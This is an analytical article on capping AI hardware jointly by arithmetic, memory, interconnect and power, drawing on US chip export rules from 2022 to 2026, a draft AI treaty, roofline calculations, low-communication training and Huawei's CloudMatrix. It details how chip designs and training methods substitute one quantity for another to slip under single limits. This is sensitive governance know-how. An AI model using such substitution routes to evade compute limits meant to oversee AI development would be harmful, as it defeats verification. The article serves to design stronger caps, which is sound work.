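# Capping several AI hardware quantities at once: how joint limits on compute, memory, interconnect and power prevent substitution

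## What a composite cap is and which hardware quantities it would limit

A composite cap on AI hardware is a set of ceilings on different hardware quantities, and a party must stay within all of them at once. The ceilings would mainly cover AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which companies train and run models, along with the memory, data links and electricity they need. The United States and China could include such a cap in an agreement to limit AI, but they have not done so. No treaty limits AI hardware, so any analysis of composite caps has to rely on US export rules, older arms-control treaties, published drafts and data about the chips.

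The argument for several ceilings begins with how chip designers respond to a narrower limit. In 2023 the US government restricted sales to China of chips above certain levels of arithmetic speed, and of arithmetic speed per unit of silicon. Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, responded with the H20, a chip just below those levels. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) estimated before mass production that the H20 would be more than 20% faster than the restricted H100 at running large language models. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, rates the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in "AI workloads". These figures can both be right because the H20 is slow at arithmetic but reads its memory quickly, which makes it weak for some jobs and strong for others.

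### The five quantities

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires companies that want a more lenient review of chip sales to China to report five specifications for each chip. The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes US export-control rules. The five specifications are arithmetic throughput, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and peak power, and they make a good list of the quantities a composite cap could limit.

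**Arithmetic throughput** is the number of calculations a chip can do in a second, usually in trillions. It matters most in training, when the chip adjusts a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) using an enormous volume of data. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, processing capability usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, which means running a finished model.

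**Memory capacity**, in gigabytes, determines how large a model a chip can hold and how much of its users' ongoing conversations it can store. Most of it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack and package beside the processor. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study of performance limits from Nvidia's research arm, find that a server needs hundreds of gigabytes to run one copy of a large language model. An operator who lacks the capacity on one chip can spread the model over several, but this adds overhead. *FLINT* (2026), a paper on adding flash memory to accelerators, attributes the overhead to communication between the chips, waiting while they synchronise, and uneven loads. An operator with too little memory per chip therefore needs more chips and better links between them.

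**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with that memory, measured in gigabytes or terabytes per second. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, it can read them 50 times a second, so a single user receives at most 50 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit. An operator can serve many users from one pass over the weights, which makes arithmetic speed matter again, but the speed each user sees still depends on bandwidth. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that higher bandwidth also lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

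**Interconnect bandwidth**, also in gigabytes per second, is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside its own package. Developers need it to train one model across thousands of chips, which must keep sharing intermediate results, and to run a model too big for one chip. The BIS definition adds up traffic in both directions, so a link that carries 450 gigabytes per second each way counts as 900. It leaves out delay, which can differ a good deal between networks with equal bandwidth. Davies and colleagues conclude that chips sharing a model must synchronise within about a millionth of a second to avoid wasting memory bandwidth.

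**Electrical power**, measured in watts for a chip and megawatts for a data centre, limits how many chips a site can run at full speed. A fixed power ceiling allows more computing over time, because newer, more efficient chips do more operations for the same electricity. BIS asks only for the chip's own peak draw. Regulators setting a ceiling on a whole country's hardware would have to decide whether to count cooling and networking equipment as well.

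BIS requires that any bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory, which includes HBM, be counted as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. But the memory definitions cover only DRAM, and the interconnect definition excludes other chips in the same package. Flash memory of the kind that *FLINT* studies would seem to fall under neither if a manufacturer put it inside the package, and a treaty that copied the US wording would have the same gap.

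### How US rules measure arithmetic

Chips work with numbers of different lengths, from 4 bits to 64, and they calculate faster with shorter ones. A bare count of operations per second would therefore depend on which length the manufacturer chose to advertise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) deals with this through a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

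TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (A × B + C) per second, in trillions, across all the processing units on the chip. TPP includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which already includes the doubling, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

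Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the rule uses the highest value. Only "dense" operations count, so TPP excludes the extra speed that manufacturers often claim from skipping zeros.

TPP is a peak figure taken from a specification sheet, and using the highest value across bit lengths means it can exceed the performance developers get from a chip. IFP reports that Nvidia's newer B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the chip's 4-bit TPP is one and a half times its 8-bit TPP, and the 4-bit figure becomes the official one. At the end of 2025, IFP knew of no leading company that trained large models in a way that used this extra speed.

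TPP also does not measure memory. The H100 and the H200 contain the same logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, so they have practically the same TPP. The H200 has six stacks of more advanced HBM, compared with the H100's five, and is better for inference. A ceiling on TPP alone would not distinguish between them.

### Fleets as lists of totals

A fleet is all the AI accelerators that a country, or the companies based in it, has in operation. One can describe it by five totals:

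Fleet = (total TPP, total memory capacity, total memory bandwidth, total interconnect bandwidth, total power)

Each total is the number of chips of each type multiplied by the specification of one chip, summed over all types. Applicants for US export licenses already calculate the first of these totals, because the export regulations, as reproduced at CustomsMobile, instruct them to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in a shipment.

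A composite cap on the fleet is a second list, with one ceiling for each total it bounds, and the fleet complies only if every total is at or below its ceiling. The ceiling a party reaches first is the binding limit on what it can build, and which ceiling that is depends on the hardware. Ten thousand H20s have about a sixth of the arithmetic of ten thousand H100s, going by IFP's comparison of the H20 with the H200, but they have more memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the H20 96 gigabytes against 80 for the original H100, so the H20 fleet holds 960,000 gigabytes and the H100 fleet 800,000. If the ceilings were 900,000 gigabytes of memory and the arithmetic of ten thousand H100s, the H20 fleet would exceed the memory limit while using about a sixth of its arithmetic allowance.

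The totals don't show how the chips are distributed. Ten thousand chips in one building can have the same total interconnect bandwidth as ten thousand spread across a hundred buildings, but only the chips in the single building readily work as one machine.

A **single-metric cap**, one of two simpler alternatives to the composite cap, limits only one quantity. TPP counts as a single metric here, even though it is calculated from a formula, because every term in the formula concerns arithmetic. The weakness of such a cap is that it allows substitution. A party held to a low level of one quantity can make up for it with another, as Nvidia did with the H20.

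An **index cap** limits a single score that a fixed formula computes from several quantities. Suppose the formula gives equal weight to arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth, both measured relative to an H100. An H100 scores 1.0, and so does a chip with a fifth of its arithmetic throughput and 1.8 times its bandwidth. An index cap therefore allows a party to trade one quantity for the other at the rate the formula sets. A composite cap with a ceiling of 1.0 on each quantity would reject the second chip because its bandwidth is too high.

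The rate in the formula also becomes outdated. For years, US export controls rated computers by a single figure called composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that an interagency group concluded the figure had not kept up with computer architecture, and the government replaced it. The old figure put cheap machines built from mass-market processors on a par with specialised vector supercomputers, which mattered far more to national security.

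### "And" and "or"

Unilateral export thresholds and published treaty drafts are the existing texts closest to a composite cap. The export thresholds have legal force, but they govern what American and some foreign firms may sell, not what either country builds for itself. The treaty drafts cover both countries, but no government has adopted one. Both kinds of text combine several quantities, and their effect depends on how they join their conditions.

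Two rules can set the same limits, A on arithmetic and B on bandwidth. The first restricts a chip only if it exceeds both limits. The second permits a chip only if it is below both.

| Chip | Restricted only if above A and above B | Permitted only if below A and below B |
|---|---|---|
| Below both limits | Free | Free |
| Above A, below B | Free | Restricted |
| Below A, above B | Free | Restricted |
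| Above both limits | Restricted | Restricted |

Under the rule in the middle column, a designer can avoid the restriction by lowering either quantity below its threshold, and may then raise the other without limit. Under the rule in the right-hand column, reaching either limit triggers the restriction. Both rules use the word "and", so a reader has to check whether the conditions describe the chips a rule restricts or the chips it permits. A composite cap has the form "permitted only if below A and below B", which means the same as "restricted if at or above A or at or above B".

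US rules contain examples of both. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips with an interconnect of 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a digest by the law firm Arent Fox. They did not cover a chip with a slower interconnect, however fast its arithmetic. The January 2026 policy takes the permissive form. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence, only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip that reaches either limit is ineligible, even if its designer lowers the other figure. The policy sets no limit on the other three specifications that exporters must report, so a designer could still add memory capacity or interconnect and stay eligible.

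A rule can also nest one form inside the other. The strictest tier of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 thresholds covers a chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area, the square millimetres of logic silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 therefore stays in this tier however low its density is, but a chip with a TPP of 2,400 moves to a second tier with lighter conditions once its die is larger than about 405 square millimetres.

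*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity (a TPP of 253,184) or accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes). Scher and colleagues consider operations per second the most important measure and HBM a lesser one, but they include memory to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters. A cluster of H20s would reach the memory threshold first. Fourteen H20s hold 1,344 gigabytes and would come under monitoring, although they have the computing capacity of only two to three H100s. If the threshold covered computing capacity alone, an owner could assemble roughly a hundred H20s without monitoring.

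## How a limit on one quantity is offset by another

A hundred H20s have low arithmetic throughput but plenty of memory, so their usefulness depends on the job. Chip designers estimate this with the roofline model, from *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009). The model shows when extra memory bandwidth makes up for low arithmetic throughput and when it has no effect.

### The roofline model

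A chip reads data from memory and calculates with it at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. Which one is slower depends on how many operations the job performs for each byte the chip reads:

Attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. On a job that does 10 operations per byte read, its memory supplies enough data for 33.5 trillion operations per second, so about 97% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. A job needs 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295, operations per byte for the chip to reach its peak. The H20 has a peak of about 148 trillion operations per second but reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so it reaches its peak at 37 operations per byte.

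| Operations per byte | H100 (trillion operations per second) | H20 (trillion operations per second) | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 124 | 148 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 147 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 335 | 148 | 0.44 |
| 295 or more | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 on any job that does fewer than about 44 operations per byte. Above that, the H100 is faster, and its advantage grows until it is almost seven times as fast.

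### Checking the 20% estimate

Text generation by a language model belongs at the top of this table. For each token, the chip uses every weight it reads in only one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the job performs about one operation per byte. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the figure at one to two. An H100 generating text for a single user uses about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity. Nvidia was able to remove most of the arithmetic capacity from the H20 without slowing this job, because the job was not using it.

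The roofline model predicts a 19% lead for the H20, based on the bandwidth ratio of 4.0 ÷ 3.35. Patel and colleagues' 2023 estimate of more than 20% is close to this, and the H20's larger memory may account for the small difference. IFP also gives 20%, but its footnote cites Patel and colleagues, so its figure is not an independent estimate.

The lead over the H100 depends on serving few users at a time. If a chip reads the weights once to produce a token for each of 50 users, it performs about 50 operations per byte of weights, and the H100 is already faster. The real figure is lower because the chip must also read each user's stored conversation separately. Operators batch users this way to cut costs.

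Results from LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang serving software, fit this pattern. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each node of eight H100s generated 22,300 tokens per second from 2,000-token prompts. *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that an H20 node generated 5,700 from 4,096-token prompts. The H100 node was about 3.9 times as fast. This comparison is rough because the prompts and software differed, but it is hard to reconcile with a 20% lead for the H20 under heavy load.

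The H20 compares far better, even with much newer chips, when it serves one user at a time. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens per second from a node of H20s with 141 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 383.7 reported for Nvidia's B300.

Real chips also fall short of the roofline. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user on four Nvidia chips. In the main test, the L4, a small chip that reads 300 gigabytes per second, reached about 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached 27%. Part of the H100's shortfall came from the delay as the host computer launched each small calculation. Removing most of that delay made the H100 about 1.26 times faster, but still far below the limit. Chen used plain software and did not test an H20, but the result suggests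 that 19% more bandwidth can yield much less than 19% more speed.

Software can also compensate for low bandwidth. When Chen compressed the model's weights to 4 bits with a well-tuned program, the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token. The H100, with eleven times the bandwidth but uncompressed weights, took 11.8. A different program for 4-bit weights took 45.2 milliseconds on the same L4, so the time saved depends on the program as well as the compression. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on fitting models to different chips, describes a similar problem with the H20. A model tuned for the H800, an earlier chip for China with the H100's arithmetic capacity, is limited by arithmetic on the later H20 and leaves memory bandwidth unused. Chinese developers therefore have to redesign some of their software to make full use of the H20's bandwidth.

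Extra memory bandwidth helps little when a chip processes many tokens at once. During prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and reuses each weight many times. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation when generating text as during prefill. Pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text, also reuses its data heavily, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) classes it as limited by arithmetic speed. An H20 does that work at about 15% of the speed of an H100, however fast its memory.

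Developers can make up for slower chips by training for longer. IFP calculates that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than about 2,700 H20s. DeepSeek reports that it trained a model of about the same size in under two months on 2,048 H800s.

The extra memory also raised Nvidia's costs. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that the H20 cost more to make than the H100 but sold for half the price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*.

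### Recomputing instead of storing

A developer short of memory can make up for it by doing more computation. In training, the chip first runs data forward through the model's layers, then works backward through them to calculate how to adjust each weight. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the weights. The developer can store the values from only some layers and recalculate the rest when the backward pass reaches them.

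In a model with 64 layers, for example, the chip might save the values at every eighth layer. It would then hold 8 saved sets and up to 8 recomputed sets at any moment, for a maximum of 16 instead of 64. In exchange, it would have to run a second forward pass. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight for each token and a backward pass about 4, so recomputing everything raises the total from 6 to 8. This increase of one third is calculated from operation counts, not measured. The increase is usually smaller in practice, because developers recompute only the values that are bulky to store and quick to calculate.

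Recomputation can save only some of the memory, because the chip cannot recalculate the weights or the optimiser's running records of past adjustments. Those have to stay in memory somewhere.

A company serving a model can also use memory to save arithmetic. The intermediate results of a conversation so far, known as the key-value cache, can fill a large part of the memory. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, explain that operators store these results between turns to avoid repeating the work. An operator with too little memory would have to discard them and process the conversation again, which is slow for long conversations. The H20 system in LMSYS's 2026 tests took 43.7 seconds to process a prompt of one million tokens. Using memory to save arithmetic makes more sense on a chip with as little arithmetic capacity as the H20.

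### Splitting a model over more chips

Splitting a model over several chips uses interconnect to make up for limited memory on each chip. DeepSeek-R1, which Zuo and colleagues ran on Huawei hardware, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, several times what any chip discussed here holds. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning each layer contains many separate sub-networks and uses only a few of them for any one token. Huawei's engineers spread the experts over 320 dies (each accelerator has two), with one expert on each die.

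Splitting a model's experts across chips pools the chips' memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic, but the system then has to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts and collect the results. Zuo and colleagues write that ordinary clusters cannot do this efficiently across many machines, because the links between machines are too slow for such frequent small messages. Many operators therefore split experts only among the chips within one machine.

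Huawei avoided that restriction with a fast network that connects every chip to every other. Huawei measured 1,943 tokens per second from each accelerator when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds for each token. The rate fell to 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds, which required smaller batches.

Splitting a model across chips gets around a limit on the memory of each chip. It doesn't get around a limit on the memory of the whole fleet, because the total memory the model needs doesn't fall.

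### Training with little communication

Limiting interconnect bandwidth looks promising because ordinary training uses so much of it. In data-parallel training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, they average their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, so that the copies stay identical. Each exchange is about as large as the model.

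In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges rare. Each group trains alone for a set number of steps, H, then compares its weights with those it started from and shares the difference. A second optimisation step combines the differences into a new common model, from which the groups start again. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but peak traffic doesn't fall, because the groups still send changes to the whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, therefore divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times.

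*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measures the cost in a small language model trained on two machines. The score is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text:

| Method | Perplexity | Data exchanged (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 34.13 | 200,000 |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 35.35 | 94 |
| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 36.37 | 23.6 |
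| The paper's new method, every 128 steps | 35.48 | 6.7 |

The loss of quality is small compared with the reduction in communication. It is also inconsistent. With four machines, DiLoCo at 128 steps did slightly better than exchanging after every step (33.33 against 34.12, where lower is better), so differences of about one point may be partly noise.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version from Google that also lets groups train without waiting for one another. A central program merges the updates from whichever groups are ready, and a slow or broken group catches up later. They trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth of data-parallel training. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7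 for the ordinary method. Results were comparable for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a mix of two kinds of Google chip that ran at different speeds, so an owner could add old hardware to a run instead of leaving it idle.

Other work is more cautious. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) starts from the problem that DiLoCo's communication savings make the combined update worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the groups' models differ slightly so that chips spend less time waiting, but finds that this must be balanced against training stability. A developer can make up for lower quality by training for longer, which substitutes time and arithmetic for interconnect.

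Nine billion parameters is also small. DeepSeek-R1 is about 75 times larger, and the Google results don't show that the method works as well at that size. However, the team reports that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips would keep fast links to each other, but the group's outside link would carry text and not gradients. The paper names advances in distributed training as a core difficulty for verification.

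By a rough calculation, DiLoCo could bring the data rate needed for training close to that needed for serving text. At the rate LMSYS measured in 2025, 128 H20s serving text at four bytes per token would send out about 0.4 megabytes per second. If the same chips took part in training a 9-billion-parameter model with 16-bit updates and 10-second steps, they would have to send 1,800 megabytes per second, about 5,000 times as much. If they shared updates only every 512 steps, they would need 3.5 megabytes per second, about 10 times as much as for serving text. The limit could still separate the two activities, but it would have to be set close to the rate that serving text requires. A larger model would widen the gap again because its updates would be larger, unless its steps also took longer.

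### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

A country that can't obtain the best chips can join a larger number of weaker ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does this with 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single-rack system of 72 chips. Each Huawei chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia one, but there are five times as many. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on their work, gives the totals:

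| Quantity | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations per second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (terabytes) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Links within the system (terabits per second, one way) | 518 | 1,075 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |

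Huawei's system is ahead of Nvidia's on every measure of performance, but it needs more power and networking equipment. It uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation by these figures. Patel and colleagues put that ratio at 2.5 and the system's total power at 4.1 times Nvidia's. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches, and needs 6,912 optical transceivers because copper cables can't link so many chips over that distance. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

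The extra electricity may not matter much to Huawei's customers. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of advanced silicon but not of power, and Tom's Hardware reports prices of $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions. At that price, the extra 414 kilowatts would cost about $200,000 a year if the system ran continuously.

The CloudMatrix's advantage in practice is probably smaller than the table suggests. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 generated tokens per second for each Nvidia chip, 3.9 times the best rate that Zuo and colleagues give for each Huawei chip. If every chip generated text at those rates, the CloudMatrix would produce about 37% more than the NVL72 while using almost four times the power. This comparison is rough because the Nvidia test used shorter inputs, which favours the Nvidia chips.

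If power were capped at the 145 kilowatts that Nvidia's NVL72 uses, Huawei's design would provide about 78 quadrillion operations per second instead of 300, less than half of what the NVL72 provides.

A power ceiling doesn't slow all work equally. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) finds that running an H200 at a lower clock speed slows prefill, which depends on arithmetic. Generating text for one user mostly involves waiting for memory, so the operator can save power by lowering the clock with little loss of speed.

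### Rates of substitution

Economists describe such exchanges by their rate of substitution: how much more of one input a producer needs to keep output the same after losing one unit of another. If useful capability F depends on arithmetic A and bandwidth B, then

Rate of substitution of B for A = (gain in F from one more unit of A) ÷ (gain in F from one more unit of B)

At one extreme, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. A producer with ten frames gains nothing from a twenty-first wheel, and running out of either part stops production. At the other extreme, two inputs can replace each other at a constant rate, as two brands of the same fuel might.

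In the roofline model, a job with a given number of operations per byte needs arithmetic and memory bandwidth in fixed proportions. The lower of the two limits sets the job's speed, so raising the higher one achieves nothing. The H20 is consistent with this. Nvidia cut arithmetic capacity that bandwidth-limited jobs left idle and added bandwidth that those jobs could use, so the added bandwidth did not replace arithmetic. A party benefits from such a change to the extent that its jobs are limited by bandwidth or can be made so.

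In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and adjusting the weights depends mainly on arithmetic speed. The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, but the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed. If a run on H100s spends 80% of its time generating and 20% adjusting, then on the same number of H20s the generating would take 0.8 ÷ 1.19 = 0.67 of the original total time and the adjusting would take 0.2 × 6.7 = 1.34, so the run would take about twice as long.

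| Job | Basis | H20s needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Roofline, arithmetic-limited | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Roofline, 80% of time generating | 2.0 |
| Serving large batches | LMSYS node results, unequal conditions | 3.9 |
| Serving one user at a time | Roofline, bandwidth-limited | 0.84 |

The figure for reinforcement learning favours the H20 because it assumes that the chips generate attempts in small batches. Developers who generate thousands of attempts at once would need more H20s. Even with small batches, the H20 would match the H100 only if a run spent about 97% of its time generating.

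### When one limit is enough

In pretraining, a limit on a fleet's total arithmetic is mostly not easy to get around, which weakens the case for composite caps. Extra memory bandwidth doesn't help, and recomputation needs more arithmetic. DiLoCo lets a developer train across distant sites, but every chip at those sites still counts towards the total, as does every chip in a CloudMatrix. A party can still achieve more under the limit by training for longer or finding better algorithms, but caps on memory or interconnect wouldn't reliably prevent either.

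The assumption that memory bandwidth can offset a limit on arithmetic is much stronger for serving models and for reinforcement learning. A party could give up 85% of its arithmetic and still generate text for small batches as fast or faster, so an agreement to limit those activities also needs a ceiling on memory bandwidth. In 2025, IFP argued for adding the same ceiling to US export rules because developers increasingly use inference to produce training data and for reinforcement learning. Heavy batching makes trading arithmetic for bandwidth less favorable, but the bandwidth ceiling is still needed.

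A limit on memory capacity or interconnect alone would be weak. Developers can get around much of a memory limit in training by recomputing values instead of storing them, which adds at most about a third more arithmetic, though the weights still have to fit somewhere. Low-communication training cuts the communication needed between sites by a factor of about 100 with little loss of quality, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters. An interconnect limit would still seriously hinder serving a model split across many chips, because that needs fast links all the time.

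Limits on individual chips are the easiest to escape. Huawei made up for chips with a third of the performance by installing five times as many, which mainly required more silicon, optical links and electricity. To prevent this substitution, a treaty that capped each chip would also have to cap the fleet's total arithmetic or power, and a power cap would most restrict the party with the less efficient chips.

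## How US chip export thresholds acquired more parameters, 2022 to 2026

US export rules offer a practical, though imperfect, test of the case for capping several quantities at once. The government first limited the performance of AI chips sold to China in October 2022, and by January 2026 it had changed the limits four times. Chip makers usually responded with a product just inside the new limit, and these products show which quantities each limit did not restrict. The test is imperfect because the rules bind only sellers, and because trade negotiations influenced the limits as well as engineering considerations did.

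### October 2022: arithmetic and interconnect together

The first rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. The chip had to score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later refined and renamed TPP, and it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. BIS excluded traffic with "volatile memories", the class that includes DRAM, from the second figure, and the rule did not limit memory bandwidth separately.

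BIS wrote the test to block some simple evasions. The test added up the arithmetic performance of every kind of processing unit on the chip, so a designer could not stay below 4,800 by dividing the work between two kinds. The interconnect condition covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher speed, which ruled out slowing the links with software that a customer could later change. For both figures, BIS used the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

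Nvidia could still avoid the controls by permanently lowering one of the two figures. Its A100 only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, with the same score but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, kept the H100's score of 15,832, more than three times the threshold, but its links to other accelerators ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Even with another 128 for its connection to the host computer, the total was only 528. DeepSeek's use of the H800 suggests that it remained a capable training chip.

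BIS used stricter wording elsewhere in the same rule, in a second control-list entry that covered chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second *or* at least 150 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth. A designer could not escape that entry by lowering only one figure. But the entry served only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and its limits were far too low to separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors.

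### October 2023: performance density replaces interconnect

A year later BIS dropped the interconnect condition, explaining that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it covered (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more were now restricted regardless of their interconnect bandwidth, so the A800 and H800 both came under control.

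If the rule had limited only arithmetic, a buyer could also have replaced each restricted chip with several smaller ones, each below 4,800 TPP. BIS gave this workaround as its reason for adding performance density. A chip with half the TPP on half the silicon has the same density as the original, so making chips smaller does not lower it.

The new rule had four tests in two tiers, and a data-centre chip that met any one of them was subject to export controls. Nvidia's H20 met none of them. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.91.

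| Tier | A chip is covered if | Why the H20 is not |
|---|---|---|
| First | TPP is at least 4,800 | TPP is 2,368 |
| First | TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 | Density is 2.91 |
| Second | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density is from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP is 32 too low |
| Second | TPP is at least 1,600 and density is from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density is 9% too low |

The H20 would have fallen in the second tier if its TPP had been 1.4% higher. For a die of its size, the density limit of 3.2 would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600, so the TPP threshold of 2,400 was the binding limit. Patel and colleagues described the chip in early November 2023, before the rule officially took effect on 17 November.

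The density tests made Nvidia use a lot of silicon for little arithmetic. With a TPP of 2,368, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have been too dense. Nvidia could use the H100's large die and disable part of it, because BIS counts the whole area, including disabled circuits. Above a TPP of 2,400, the minimum area roughly doubles, because a chip then needs a density below 1.6 to avoid the controls, which means more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A lithography machine can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the designer would have to join at least two dies.

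The density limits prevent buyers from substituting several small chips for one large chip only when each small chip has a TPP of at least 1,600. None of the four tests applies below that, however dense the chip. Three chips rated at 1,599 have a combined TPP of 4,797, almost the same as one chip at the 4,800 threshold, though their owner has to pay for more packages and more links between them.

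None of the four tests measures memory or interconnect, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100. It also restored the 900-gigabyte-per-second links that it had removed from the H800, because the limit on them no longer applied. BIS said in reply to one public comment that the revised entry retains the transfer-rate parameter, but the four tests contain no such condition. In another reply, BIS confirmed that the controls do not cover the routers and switches that connect accelerators.

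Dropping the interconnect condition also extended the controls to products that had little to do with large-scale AI, such as gaming cards. These cards can do a great deal of arithmetic but lack fast links to other cards, so the 2022 rule had not covered them. In 2023 BIS therefore exempted chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. Sellers of more powerful gaming chips could notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, and at the end of 2023 the company introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

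### The complaints about complexity

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 controls, several of which said the controls were hard to apply. One commenter argued that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rules, and that smaller companies would either break them unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. Another estimated that the controls affected tens of millions of components, other products, software and technologies.

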